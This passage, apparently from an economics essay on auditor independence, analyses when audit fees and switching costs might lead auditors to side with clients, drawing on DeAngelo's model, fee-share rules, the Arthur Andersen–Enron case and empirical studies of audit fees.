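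If the manager decides on renewal, the auditor risks losing the same 45.45 by refusing to collude. *Auditor Independence, Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Legal Liability* examines this case, in which auditors collude with managers because they hope to be reappointed, and legal liability has to be high enough to stop them. Lee and Gu, by contrast, see future fees as a partial substitute for liability.

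At many companies, both the manager and the owners have some influence over whether the auditor is dismissed. Suppose an auditor that refuses to collude runs a 30 percent risk that the manager gets it removed, and one that colludes runs a 40 percent risk that the owners find out and remove it. The expected loss is 13.64 from refusing and 18.18 from colluding, so the rents give the auditor a reason to refuse. Doubling the stake doubles both losses, but colluding still has the larger one. If the auditor has no other reason to prefer either course, it has an incentive to side with whichever party is more likely to dismiss it, and a larger stake only strengthens that incentive.

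Putting owners in charge may not protect lenders and future shareholders, who also rely on the audit but do not hire the auditor. Lee and Gu's set-up does not address this limit. Owners who are about to sell their shares, or who need a loan, may want a flattering opinion just as much as the managers do. In that case, rents that bind the auditor to the owners do not protect anyone outside the company.

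### What audit committees change

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to move the decision to dismiss an auditor away from managers by making the audit committee responsible for the auditor. A finance director who wants to punish an auditor now has to persuade the committee, which can also hear the auditor's side of the dispute. This lowers the dismissal effect (d), the rise in the probability of dismissal that an unwelcome report causes. If a hostile manager could once raise that probability by 80 percentage points and can now raise it by only 10, the auditor's expected loss falls from 36.36 to 4.55, although the stake has not changed.

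How far the risk falls depends on how much audit committees rely on managers. Vandennieuwenhuysen (2024), in *The Auditor Selection Process*, studied how eight large Dutch companies chose their auditors. Management took a significant part in every step, and the audit committee's role was limited. The companies ran formal procedures that followed best-practice guidelines, some of which audit firms had written, but they used their scorecards mostly to make the process look orderly. They saw little difference in quality between the bidders and didn't know how much work the audit would need, so they based their decision largely on other signs of a good auditor, above all whether they could work well with the people involved.

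Preferring auditors one gets on with doesn't necessarily mean preferring lenient ones. Vandennieuwenhuysen also found some evidence that audits are better when the lead partner's past experience matches the client, and that such engagements last longer. The managers who deal with the auditors every day may well know best which of them are competent, but they also know best which of them object most often. A committee that hears only that the relationship has become difficult can't tell whether the managers' complaint is about incompetence or frequent objections. The evidence from eight companies choosing auditors in one country doesn't show how often managers use their influence to settle a dispute, but it does show that they can keep much of that influence when formal responsibility changes.

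Compulsory tenders are another attempt to restrict the client's choice. Since 2015, companies in Britain's FTSE 350 index have had to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* argues that tenders make the client's threat less credible, but this depends on the company accepting the lowest bid. The Dutch companies did not choose their auditors that way, and where managers can favour the bidder they find most agreeable, a tender lets them replace a difficult auditor without having to explain why.

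Mandatory rotation forces the auditor out after a fixed number of years, whatever anyone at the company thinks. In its last permitted year, the auditor has no future fees from the client to lose, so neither a manager nor a vigilant owner can use those fees as a threat. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* cites a 2018 paper by Dordzhieva in which rotation can damage independence for a related reason: it weakens the discipline that comes from wanting to stay. Whether rotation helps therefore depends on who would otherwise have decided whether to keep the auditor.

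### Dependence without start-up or switching costs

In DeAngelo's model, start-up and switching costs are what make an auditor dependent on its client. If K and S are both zero, the first fee and the later fee are both 100, which is what the audit costs. The client can then leave at any time at no cost, and the auditor loses nothing if it does.

That result depends as much on perfect competition as on the absence of the two costs. Suppose that only a few firms are big enough to audit the company, and each charges 110 for an audit that costs 100. There is still nothing to learn about the client and no cost of switching. An auditor that expects to keep the client indefinitely would lose 10 a year if dismissed. At a discount rate of 10 percent, its stake is 100, more than twice the stake in the original example. The client could replace it at no cost, and the other firms would be glad to earn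 the 10 themselves.

An auditor can also depend on a client that brings it no profit. If an audit costs 100 and the fee is 100, 60 of the cost may be pay for staff whom the firm can't dismiss or use elsewhere until next year. Losing the client just before the work begins would then save only 40, leaving the auditor 60 worse off that year. This potential loss shrinks as the firm finds other work for its staff, but it may be large at the time of a dispute with the client.

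*A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and “Lowballing”* (1994) describes another way auditors can become dependent on clients, without start-up or switching costs. In its model, auditors differ in their costs and in the quality of their work, and an incumbent and its client know more than outsiders about how these will change. These conditions are enough to produce both low first fees and biased reports. The paper tested the model in 16 laboratory markets with several buyers and sellers. Sellers bid low at the start, as predicted, though mostly not at the exact prices the model predicted. They misreported only when the extra future profit exceeded the extra cost of misreporting. People playing an auditor in a laboratory don't risk a career or a lawsuit, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real auditors give in to clients. But it supports the view that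 they would respond to future profit whatever its source.

Outside accounting, car exhaust testing comes close to the zero-cost case, because a garage has little to learn about each car and the owner can easily go elsewhere next time. The garage may still want the customer back. A reform that made audits easier to hand over, such as requiring the old auditor to pass its working papers to the new one, would reduce the rents that come from K and S. But any ordinary profit margin would remain, as it may for the garage, and the client could more easily threaten to take it away.

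## How large the rents must be to bend an opinion

An auditor that reports a problem may lose the client, but hiding the problem risks discovery, which can bring lawsuits, penalties and the loss of other clients' trust. A purely self-interested auditor would compare the two expected losses.

### Comparing the two losses

Suppose an auditor has N clients, each worth the same stake Q, and finds a problem at one of them. Reporting it raises the probability of dismissal by d, so the auditor can expect to lose d × Q. If it bends its opinion instead, someone finds out with probability p. The auditor then loses L in damages, penalties and other costs, plus a share δ of its stakes in the other N − 1 clients. Bending pays when

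d·Q > p·(L + δ(N − 1)Q)

This simplifies DeAngelo's reasoning and is not a formula from her papers. It leaves out conscience, and it treats a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 50. The rents would have to be larger to bend the opinion of an auditor that fears ruin.

The stake in the running example is 45.45. Let d be 0.3, p be 0.05 and δ be 0.2, all invented values. Reporting the problem then costs the auditor 0.3 × 45.45 = 13.64 in expected income. If this is its only client, bending the opinion costs it 0.05 × L, so bending pays as long as L is below about 273, which is six times the stake because d is six times p.

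If L is zero, only the risk of losing other clients deters the auditor. Each of them adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 45.45 = 0.45 to the expected cost of bending, and thirty add 13.64. Thirty other clients are therefore enough to deter the auditor even if no court or regulator punishes it. If the auditor would also lose the client whose opinion it bent upon discovery, L is at least 45.45, and twenty-five other clients are enough.

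Dividing both sides by p·Q shows what the size of the rents does:

d/p > L/Q + δ(N − 1)

The stake now appears only in L/Q. Suppose the auditor has ten clients and would lose 500 in damages. With a stake of 45.45 per client, the right-hand side is 11 + 1.8 = 12.8, which is above 6, so the auditor reports the problem. With a stake of 200, it is 2.5 + 1.8 = 4.3, and the auditor gains by bending its opinion. An auditor with the same stake of 200 would report if the damages were 1,000, or if it had forty clients and faced no damages at all. The decision therefore depends on the rent at risk from reporting relative to the expected losses from getting caught, so there is no fixed size of rent at which opinions start to bend.

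### Which term matters most

The table changes one value at a time. The middle column is for an auditor with a single client, and the last is for an auditor that faces no damages or penalties.

| Case | Bending pays if L is below | Other clients needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 273 | 30 |
| d = 0.1 | 91 | 10 |
| d = 0.6 | 545 | 60 |
| p = 0.01 | 1,364 | 150 |
| p = 0.2 | 68 | 8 |
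| δ = 0.05 | 273 | 120 |
| δ = 1 | 273 | 6 |

Doubling d has the same effect as halving p. But a fall in p can do more harm, because d can rise only a little more than threefold from 0.3, while an auditor that thinks nobody will ever look may put p at 0.001. At that p, the auditor would bend for any L below about 13,600, and it would take 1,500 other clients to stop it. However, a reform that brings d close to zero removes the temptation even if detection remains poor.

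The probability of discovery also depends on what happens to the client. In McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars* (2003), an auditor's false report is discovered only if the client fails, which triggers an investigation. The auditor then has to leave the industry. The smallest bribe an auditor will accept is the probability of getting caught times the value of its future fees. If a troubled client has a 40 percent chance of failing and those fees are worth 50, the client must offer at least 20. This calculation matches the right-hand side of the inequality for an auditor with one client, with the bribe in place of d·Q.

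If a client's failure exposes its auditor, auditors should be most careful with companies close to collapse. A company that inflates its profits a little and survives may never expose its auditor. The same auditor could insist on a going-concern warning at one client and yield to another on the value of its inventory, with no change in the auditor's character or fees.

Discovery can also take years, which weakens the threat. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss four years away counts about two-thirds as much as the same loss today. The auditor with one client would then bend for any L below 399 instead of 273, and without damages it would take forty-four other clients, instead of thirty, to deter it.

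### Other clients as a bond

DeAngelo's second 1981 paper, *Auditor size and audit quality*, used the stakes in other clients to explain why some audit firms deserve more trust than others. Simunic and Stein describe these stakes as a "collateral bond", something of value that the firm forfeits if it misbehaves. A firm with many clients has posted a larger bond than a firm with few, and it gains no more by pleasing any one client. DeAngelo concluded that a firm's size is a reasonable guide to its independence and the quality of its audits.

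Start-up and switching costs can therefore protect independence as well as threaten it. Arruñada makes the same point about an auditor's knowledge of its clients. The threat of losing that knowledge makes an auditor with a single client more willing to give in, but it protects the independence of an auditor with many clients.

The bond works only if the other clients react to a scandal at their auditor. A sound company wants lenders to believe its accounts, and lenders will believe them less after a scandal. Arruñada notes that such a client can leave and give up what it has invested in the relationship, or stay and demand a lower fee. A spillover share of 0.2 could mean that six of thirty clients leave, or that all thirty stay and push the yearly quasi-rent down from 4.55 to 3.64. Switching costs make each client's stake valuable, but they also discourage clients from leaving, which protects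 part of the bond from being forfeited.

Arruñada also argues that independence may depend more on how varied a firm's clients are than on its size, because larger firms tend to have larger clients. For example, suppose two firms each have client stakes totaling 1,500 and face no damages. The first has 33 clients worth 45.45 each. Reporting a problem costs it 13.64 in expected income and bending costs it 14.55, so it reports. The second has three clients worth 500 each. Reporting costs it 150 and bending costs it 10, so it bends, because a third of its total stake is in the client it would be reporting on.

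Simunic and Stein found parts of DeAngelo's second paper "very vague", in particular the link between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a problem. The bond gives a firm a stronger reason to report problems than to look hard for them, since an auditor that overlooks a problem can plead an honest mistake. Arruñada, by contrast, calls the connection between size and technical competence "unquestionable" but qualifies the connection between size and independence. On either view, large firms may do better audits on average, but if competence explains the difference, it is little evidence of whether they stand up to clients.

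McLennan and Park raise a different doubt, about where the bond comes from. Their model has no start-up or switching costs, so an honest auditor's only bond is the extra fee that its reputation earns. That extra fee eventually shrinks as more auditors gain such a reputation, and beyond a certain number of them, refusing bribes is no longer profitable. Reputation therefore survives only if something keeps new firms out of the trusted group. DeAngelo's model needs no such barrier, because competition lowers the first fee and leaves the later rents in place. The bond in her model grows with start-up costs (K) and switching costs (S).

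Research on whether larger firms do better audits has become less favourable to DeAngelo's conclusion. Simunic and Stein describe an early test by Nichols and Smith, who followed 51 listed companies that moved between the eight largest accounting firms and smaller ones in 1973–79. Share prices tended to rise after a move to a large firm and fall after a move away, as her argument implies, but the differences were not statistically significant. Francis, whose own early studies favoured the large firms, now says that their advantage is not universal and depends on conditions. Minutti-Meza cites two studies from 2010 which suggest that the difference may lie in the clients, since large firms audit large companies. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of audits of US securities brokers, cites research in which the advantage disappears where failures are unlikely to come to light or institutions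 are weak. That last result follows from the inequality, because a bond does not deter when p is close to zero.

### How much a large firm stands to lose

The accounting profession has defended itself with the same reasoning. In *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 report for the AICPA, Antle, Griffin and colleagues argue that any threat to a firm's independence threatens all of its audit revenue. The six largest firms together earned over $6 billion from audits in 1996. In 1993 they spent over $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence. Litigation losses also contributed to the bankruptcy of the seventh-largest firm, Laventhol & Horwath, in 1990.

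Revenue greatly overstates the bond. In the running example, only 4.55 of every 104.55 in fees is quasi-rent. If the same proportion held for the six firms, their $6 billion in fees would contain about $260 million of quasi-rent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the total stake would be about $2.6 billion, or about $435 million per firm, which is still a large amount to risk for one client.

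The litigation figures need a correction too. Antle and colleagues say that plaintiffs rarely named a lack of independence as the cause of their loss. Auditors can also be sued when they honestly miss a fraud, or when they did nothing wrong but have more money than their bankrupt client. L should include only the additional loss from bending an opinion. If courts made auditors pay the same amount after every corporate collapse, lawsuits would give an auditor that had already found a problem much less reason to report it.

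### When a partner or a local office decides

A partner leads each audit, usually from a local office that negotiates with the client and signs the report. Reynolds and Francis therefore argue that dependence should be measured within each office rather than across the whole firm. Using clients' sales as a stand-in for their fees, they calculate that the largest client of each of the five biggest US firms made up less than 0.2 percent of the firm's total. Within the local offices, the average client made up about 8 percent of the office's total.

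That average mostly reflects how few clients an office has. The 499 offices in the sample averaged 13.5 listed clients, with a range of one to 139. Dependence can be far above 8 percent in an office with a single dominant client.

For an office with 13.5 equal clients, the other clients add 5.68 to the expected cost of bending, less than half of the 13.64 that the office would lose by reporting. Bending pays unless damages and penalties would cost the office at least 159. But a scandal may do more damage to the office responsible than to the rest of the firm. Wilson and Grimlund (1990), cited by Reynolds and Francis, found that after the SEC had criticised an audit, the office responsible had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices did. If the office would lose half of its stakes in other clients instead of a fifth, that expected loss alone would deter it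 from bending.

The result for a partner depends on how the firm shares its profit. A hypothetical firm has 100 partners and 300 equal clients, three for each partner. Reporting a problem costs the firm as a whole 13.64 and bending costs it 135.91, so it wants its partners to report. The table shows one partner's expected loss, leaving out any personal penalty.

| How the firm pays the partner | Loss from reporting | Loss from bending |
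|---|---|---|
| Profit from the partner's own clients | 13.64 | 0.91 |
| Equal share of the firm's profit | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| Half of each | 6.89 | 1.13 |

A partner with an equal share has the firm's incentives on a smaller scale. If the pay formula combines an equal share with pay based on the partner's own clients, those clients need to count for only about 9 percent of it before the partner gains by bending an opinion. Firms know about this danger. Arruñada reports that they do not base partners' pay mainly on revenue or short-term local profit, that they move partners off public clients after a number of years, and that staff from one region inspect the work of another. Reynolds and Francis are less sure about pay, and say only that losing a client lowers a partner's income to the extent that the firm ties that income to the partner's clients.

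Partners also have careers to lose. Even a partner whose entire income comes from three clients would report the problem if discovery cost more than about 255, which is equivalent to permanently losing 25.5 a year in other pay. A partner who could lose a licence and a well-paid job might easily face a loss that large. The deterrent is weaker for a partner near retirement, who may have left by the time anyone discovers the problem.

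### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the Houston energy company Enron from 1985 until Enron dismissed it on January 17, 2002. Andersen gave clean opinions on Enron's accounts for 1997 to 2000. In November 2001 Enron announced that those accounts were wrong, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy.

A large part of the correction concerned two partnerships, JEDI and Chewco, whose debts Enron had kept off its own balance sheet. It could do so only if outside investors had put at least 3 percent of Chewco's capital, or $11.49 million, at risk. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, filed in a disciplinary case against seven accountants, alleges that JEDI's own money secured part of that investment and that an Enron employee controlled Chewco. Including the two partnerships reduced Enron's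 reported profit by $405 million over the four years and added between $561 million and $711 million to its debt in each year.

In February 2001, nine months before the correction, Andersen considered whether to keep Enron as a client. According to CNNMoney (2002), an internal e-mail recorded the decision to stay and described the fees, which could reach $100 million, as a primary consideration. Fox News (2015) reports that those present also discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership while working for Enron, and judged that Andersen could manage the risks. Andersen replied that the memo was merely a standard annual review of whether to retain a client, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*.

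A firm that conducts such reviews will naturally look at both income and risk. The e-mail shows Andersen weighing roughly the quantities in the inequality, but it does not show that anyone approved figures they believed to be wrong. The discussion of Fastow's partnership also does not prove that Andersen knew what was wrong with Chewco.

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, in effect used DeAngelo's argument to defend the firm. According to CFO, he said on television that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron had been "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". Even $100 million would have been only 1 percent. If quasi-rents were the same proportion of fees at every client, and d and δ were 0.3 and 0.2 as before, bending an opinion for Enron would have been profitable for Andersen only if it put the chance of discovery below 1.5 percent. Including damages would lower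 that limit further.

If the firm had known that it would lose every client if discovered, the limit would have been 0.3 percent. But this was hard to foresee even after Enron's bankruptcy. According to a legal memo of January 28, 2002, held by The Lipton Archive (2002), Andersen's other clients had no reputational reason yet to switch. In March, a grand jury indicted the firm for obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and the firm collapsed. The collapse is a poor measure of δ because nobody can tell how many clients would have left over the audits alone, without the indictment.

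David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, was in a very different position from the firm, because a client that provides 1 percent of a firm's fees can be most of a partner's business. Andersen blamed Duncan alone for the destruction of the documents and fired him. That fits the objection that a partner can act against the firm's interest, but Andersen had a strong incentive to present the case this way. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), the subcommittee's chairman pointed out that Andersen's legal group did not tell staff to stop destroying documents until November 9, after the firm had received a subpoena. Duncan also did not decide alone to keep Enron as a client, since several executives took part in the February meeting.

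Several explanations therefore remain possible. Andersen may have thought discovery unlikely, the people close to the client may have followed their own interests, or the auditors may have believed the accounts were acceptable. The firm blamed Enron's executives and directors for the collapse in the Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002). The case still counts against a strong version of DeAngelo's conclusion, because Andersen had a very large bond and gave clean opinions on badly wrong accounts for four years.

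### Limits on a client's share of fees

Professional codes and laws use a simpler measure of dependence, the client's share of the auditor's total fees. Britain's Ethical Standard does not allow a firm to audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 percent of its fees, or an unlisted one that regularly provides more than 15 percent. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from a listed company for two years in a row must have another accountant review the audit, and after five years it must normally give up the client. The EU's 2014 audit regulation requires an auditor that has received more than 15 percent of its fees from a client for three years to discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee.

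A limit of this kind requires a firm to have a minimum number of clients. If all clients are equal, the minimum is seven under a 15 percent limit and ten under a 10 percent limit. The table shows how much more deterrence the auditor in the running example would need.

| Clients | Share of each | L needed to deter bending | δ needed if L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 273 | no value is enough |
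| 7 | 14.3% | 218 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 191 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5% | 100 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 3.2% | 0 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, a 15 percent limit is strict enough on its own only if the auditor would lose all of its other clients when caught. Otherwise the limit has to be combined with damages and penalties. It may be unnecessary for an auditor that expects to pay heavy damages and penalties if caught, while even 10 percent may be far too high for one that expects to pay nothing, so no single percentage can be right for both.

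Fee shares are also a poor measure of an auditor's dependence when clients differ. Suppose an audit firm earns 1,000 a year in fees, including 200 from a large retailer with simple, orderly records and 50 from a small manufacturer with a complicated set of foreign subsidiaries. The discount rate is 10 percent.

| | Retailer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm's fees | 20% | 5% |
| Yearly fee | 200 | 50 |
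| Recurring cost | 198 | 40 |
| Quasi-rent per year | 2 | 10 |
| Start-up plus switching cost | 22 | 110 |
| Stake | 20 | 100 |

The retailer exceeds both the 10 and the 15 percent limits and the manufacturer is well below them, but the firm would lose five times as much if the manufacturer left. With d at 0.3, reporting a problem would cost the firm 6 in expected income at the retailer and 30 at the manufacturer. Enforcing either limit would therefore make the firm give up the retailer, which has less power over it.

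Income from other services distorts the measure further. A single large advisory job raises the client's share of fees that year but adds nothing to the stake once the work is finished. Consulting that the firm expects to continue does add to the stake, and may well be more profitable than the audit. Antle and colleagues put the six largest firms' consulting income from their SEC-registered audit clients at $1 billion in 1996.

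Regulators can at least check a fee share from the firm's books, whereas the stake depends on costs that are hard to observe. A more practical improvement might be to apply the limit to individual offices, where the decisions are made. Enron accounted for 1 percent of Andersen's fees, so it would have passed every limit that applies to a whole firm. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard that warned individual offices against relying on one client for a significant part of their fees, and suggested 15 percent as a rule of thumb.

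## How large the rents are in financial auditing

The costs in the running example are invented. Audit firms don't publish what they spend on getting to know a new client, so researchers have estimated the real costs from surveys, how fees change over an engagement, and clients' choices of auditor.

### What a change of auditor costs

After Enron, the US Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms every few years and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to study the idea. For *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), GAO sent questionnaires to 97 accounting firms, nearly all those with ten or more listed clients, and to the finance chiefs of 330 of the largest US companies. Seventy-four firms and 201 finance chiefs replied.

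About 96 percent of the audit firms said that a first audit costs more than later ones. Based on the most common answers, GAO estimated this extra cost, the start-up cost K, at 21 to 39 percent of the cost of a repeat audit. The companies expected to spend 1 to 14 percent of the first year's fee on choosing a new auditor and another 11 to 39 percent on helping it understand the business. These two expenses are the part of the switching cost, S, that a company can easily count.

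The table applies DeAngelo's formulas to these answers, with a recurring cost of 100 and a discount rate of 10 percent. GAO's totals imply that GAO applied the companies' percentages to a first fee of 121 at the low end and 139 at the high end, and the table does the same.

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost, K | 21 | 39 |
| Client's cost of choosing an auditor | 1.2 | 19.5 |
| Client's cost of helping the new auditor | 13.3 | 54.2 |
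| K + S | 35.5 | 112.7 |
| Stake, Q | 32.3 | 102.4 |
| Later fee, F | 103.2 | 110.2 |
| First fee, F1 | 88.7 | 36.6 |

On these figures, an incumbent auditor that loses a client loses quasi-rents worth between a third of one year's audit cost and slightly more than a full year's. The yearly quasi-rent is only 3 to 10 percent of the recurring cost.

The last row is a reason to distrust the high-end estimates. If switching cost clients that much, competing auditors would do first audits for about a third of the later fee, and no study reports discounts that large as normal. Survey respondents also had a motive to exaggerate, because nearly all of them opposed compulsory rotation and they were estimating what changing auditors would cost under such a rule. GAO offered the totals only as an illustration.

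The figure for K may still be too low. More than 83 percent of the respondents who expressed a view said that an auditor needs to spend extra on learning about a company for at least the first two to three years. If the extra cost were 30 in the first year, 15 in the second and 5 in the third, K would be about 48 in present value instead of 30.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s, so researchers can study actual engagements. Cameran and co-authors found that incoming auditors worked more hours than usual in the first year, charged less than usual for them, and charged more than usual later. Recorded hours are better evidence of a start-up cost than survey answers, and they partly address Simunic and Stein's complaint that nobody had shown a learning curve.

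All of these amounts are small relative to the size of the company. GAO found that audit fees averaged 0.04 percent of operating costs at 23 selected large companies. At that rate, a company with operating costs of $5 billion would pay about $2 million for its audit, and changing auditors would cost the company itself roughly $0.3 million to $1.5 million. If a qualified opinion would raise its borrowing costs by $20 million, then under the switching rule that ignores fees, the company would gain by leaving if a new auditor were 1.5 to 7 percentage points more likely to give a clean opinion. The switching costs counted here are therefore unlikely to stop a company from leaving its auditor in a serious dispute.

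### Whether auditors discount the first year

About 85 percent of the firms in GAO's survey said they usually absorb the extra cost of a first audit because they want to keep the client, and some said they recover it over the following years. About 87 percent expected to pass the cost on immediately if a rule limited how long they could audit a client. This closely matches DeAngelo's account of low-balling.

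US studies from the 1980s and 1990s seemed to confirm DeAngelo's prediction that auditors discount their first-year fees. They found that new clients paid about 25 percent less in the first year than similar companies paid an auditor they already had. Simon and Francis (1988), one of the best known of these studies, also found smaller discounts in the next two years, whereas in DeAngelo's model the fee reaches its full level in the second year.

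A discount could equally come from Dye's mechanism, in which the client later overpays for leniency that investors can't see. Where companies must publish their audit fees, DeAngelo's model still predicts discounts, while Dye's predicts none. Craswell and Francis tested this in 1999 using data from Australia, which had such a rule, and found no general first-year discount. Only companies that moved from a smaller audit firm to one of the eight largest paid less at first. The lack of a general discount supports Dye's model, but the exception suggests that large firms may also discount a first audit to let new clients judge its quality.

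US audit fees have been public since 2000, but most later studies still found discounts for new clients. Barua and colleagues counted 27 studies that did so among 34 published between 2011 and 2018, and traced the finding to a quirk in the disclosure rule. A company that replaces its auditor in September has usually already paid the old one to review two sets of quarterly accounts, but it has to publish only the new auditor's fee, which covers part of the year. A researcher who compares this fee with another company's full-year fee will mistake the difference for a discount.

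The error in measuring the fee discount is large. In a sample of 3,102 auditor changes from 2004 to 2015, only 17 percent happened in the first quarter of the company's financial year. The apparent discount ranged from about 45 percent to about 2 percent, depending on which auditor's fee was counted.

Barua and colleagues then removed the error in several ways. Where companies had published both auditors' fees, the two together came to about 6.5 percent more than a continuing auditor would have charged. In the new auditor's first full year, its fee was about normal. They also estimated that the new auditor would have charged about 15 percent more than normal if the company had appointed it on the first day of the year. This last figure is the least certain, because few companies change auditors that early and the direct estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.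 The evidence that the average discount disappears is much stronger than the evidence for a premium.

The first fee matters here because it indicates the size of the auditor's stake in keeping the client. The next table assumes a recurring cost of 100, a start-up cost of 30, a discount rate of 10 percent and no profit over the whole engagement.

| First fee compared with later fee | First fee | Later fee | Stake |
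|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent lower | 78.8 | 105.1 | 51.2 |
| The same | 102.7 | 102.7 | 27.3 |
| 15 percent higher | 116.5 | 101.3 | 13.5 |

The auditor has about half a year's audit cost at stake if the older studies are right, and perhaps a quarter or less if Barua and colleagues are right. The last row of the table can't arise in DeAngelo's model, because a first-year premium would require a negative switching cost. Auditors that charge a premium must be setting fees in some other way, for example by asking for part of the start-up cost in advance because they aren't sure of keeping the client. The stake can be larger than the table shows if auditors make a profit over the whole engagement.

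The disclosure quirk can't explain the discounts of the 1980s, because the rule behind it didn't exist yet. Both sets of results may be correct, in which case discounts were common in the United States while fees were private and faded once fees became public, as Dye's model predicts. But Arthur Andersen collapsed and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in the same years, and either event could have changed how firms price new clients.

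A newer study, *Are Audit Fees Discounted in Initial Year Audit Engagements?* (2026), complicates that reading. It applied the correction for part-year fees to 5,568 company-years from 2007 to 2018, all for foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, and still found discounts. The extent of the discounts varied with the regulatory environment and with the company's economic importance to its auditor, counting both audit and other services. An auditor that expects consulting work to follow may discount the first audit to win that work.

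### How fees change as the years pass

Ghosh and Siriviriyakul (2018) found that the Big Four, the four firms that audit nearly all large US companies, kept raising their fees over many years with a client, whereas in DeAngelo's model fees rise only once. Their fees were about 13 percent above the first-year level in the second year and more than 32 percent above it after the twelfth. Companies with long-serving Big Four auditors also got their audit reports faster. If faster reports mean less work, the auditors' costs fell while their fees rose, so their quasi-rents grew. Smaller audit firms showed no such pattern.

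The first step of that increase is doubtful because part-year fees may have made the first-year level look too low. The rise of about 17 percent between the second year and the years after the twelfth doesn't depend on the first-year figure, but it has other possible causes. A company that has kept its auditor for twelve years may have become harder to audit in ways the statistics don't measure.

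Estimating the stake requires knowing what the audits cost as well as having an accurate fee path. Suppose the recurring cost is 100 a year and the first fee is also 100. If the fee then rises 32 percent, the quasi-rent is 32 a year, worth 320 at a 10 percent discount rate, or more than three years' audit cost. If the first fee was instead a discounted 84.55, as in the running example, the same percentage rise brings the fee to 111.61, so the quasi-rent is 11.61 a year and the stake is about 116.

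Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, reach a different conclusion about fees. They estimated a model in which audit firms compete for clients year after year, and found that a longer engagement lowers both the cost of the audit and the fee. Some of the saving from learning therefore goes to the client, which DeAngelo's model rules out because in it the incumbent sets the fee. The quasi-rent can still grow if the cost falls by more than the fee. For example, if the cost drops from 100 to 90 while the fee drops from 105 to 98, the yearly quasi-rent grows from 5 to 8. The two studies disagree about who benefits from experience, but both support the view that experience makes audits cheaper.

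### What it takes to make a client leave

Surveys count the hours and money a company spends on changing auditors, but they miss other reasons to stay, such as the trouble of explaining a new auditor to lenders. In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson (2013) tried to capture all these reasons by using companies' choices of auditor to infer how much they value their present one.

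One study estimated how US listed companies chose auditors in 2008 to 2010, treating each Big Four firm as a separate product and the smaller firms together as a fifth. In the model, a company's choice could depend on the fee, the company's size and industry, and whether it already used that auditor. There was no record of what the rejected auditors would have charged, so the study predicted those fees from what other companies paid.

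About 95 percent of companies kept their auditor from one year to the next. A 10 percent higher fee cut the chance that a company would choose an average auditor by about 15 to 17 percent, but it cut the chance that a company would keep its existing Big Four auditor by only about 0.5 to 1 percent. An incumbent with a 95 percent chance of renewal could raise its fee by 10 percent and still have about a 94 percent chance.

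This estimate is hard to reconcile with DeAngelo's model, in which the incumbent charges the most it can and any further increase drives the client away. A firm that could raise its fee by a tenth and lose almost no clients would surely keep doing so. The estimate probably holds only for the modest fee differences of an ordinary year, because a large increase would prompt the company to ask for other bids. It is also partly a product of the method, since in this type of model an option that nearly everyone picks is bound to look insensitive to price. The 95 percent renewal rate shows that clients stay, but they may stay because leaving is costly or because they chose an auditor that suited them.

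Whether a client already used an auditor mattered a great deal to its choice, but how long it had used that auditor made little difference. If switching costs built up year by year, long-standing clients should be noticeably less likely to switch. So growing switching costs are not a good explanation for the rising fees that Ghosh and Siriviriyakul found.

Gerakos and Syverson also estimate that mandatory rotation after ten years would cost US listed companies $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion, and rotation after four years $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion. Total audit fees for these companies were $11 billion in 2010, so the losses equal 22 to 33 percent of a year's fees under the ten-year rule and 39 to 50 percent under the four-year rule. The upper figures include the higher fees that auditors would charge under the new rules. These losses don't translate directly into S, because they include whatever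 a client loses by having to use an auditor that suits it less. They do suggest that changing auditors costs clients more than the low end of GAO's ranges, about 12 percent of a first-year fee.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 offers a check that doesn't depend on such a model, because its clients had to find another auditor. Many of Andersen's audit teams moved to other firms, so a client could keep the people who knew its books. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, studied 407 former clients and found that those with higher switching costs were more likely to follow their old team, while those whose owners had more reason to worry about managers' conduct were more likely to break with it.

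A client that follows its audit team to a new firm avoids both costs, because the auditors already know the client and don't need to be taught. The fees partly fit this explanation. In cities where no other firm had bought the local Andersen office, clients that looked for a new auditor on the open market got a discount. Clients that moved with an office to its new owner got no discount and paid no premium, because the old team was in effect still the incumbent and didn't have to bid for future income. Clients that turned down the new owner and went elsewhere paid a premium, which DeAngelo's model doesn't predict.

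### Rents or hidden costs

Most research on auditors' rents has lacked cost figures. Researchers usually predict each company's audit fee from its size, complexity and risk, then treat the difference between the actual and predicted fee as a possible rent. If a company pays $1.3 million when similar companies pay $1 million, the auditor may be earning $300,000 more than it needs to, or it may be doing $300,000 of extra work that the researcher can't see, such as sorting out bad records at a foreign subsidiary.

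Companies with unexplained high audit fees tend to have less reliable accounts, and researchers disagree about why. Choi and colleagues (2010) concluded that auditors go easy on clients who overpay them, while Hribar and colleagues (2014) concluded that auditors work harder on bad accounts and charge for the extra work. Regulators would want to prevent auditors from going easy on clients but encourage them to do more work on bad accounts.

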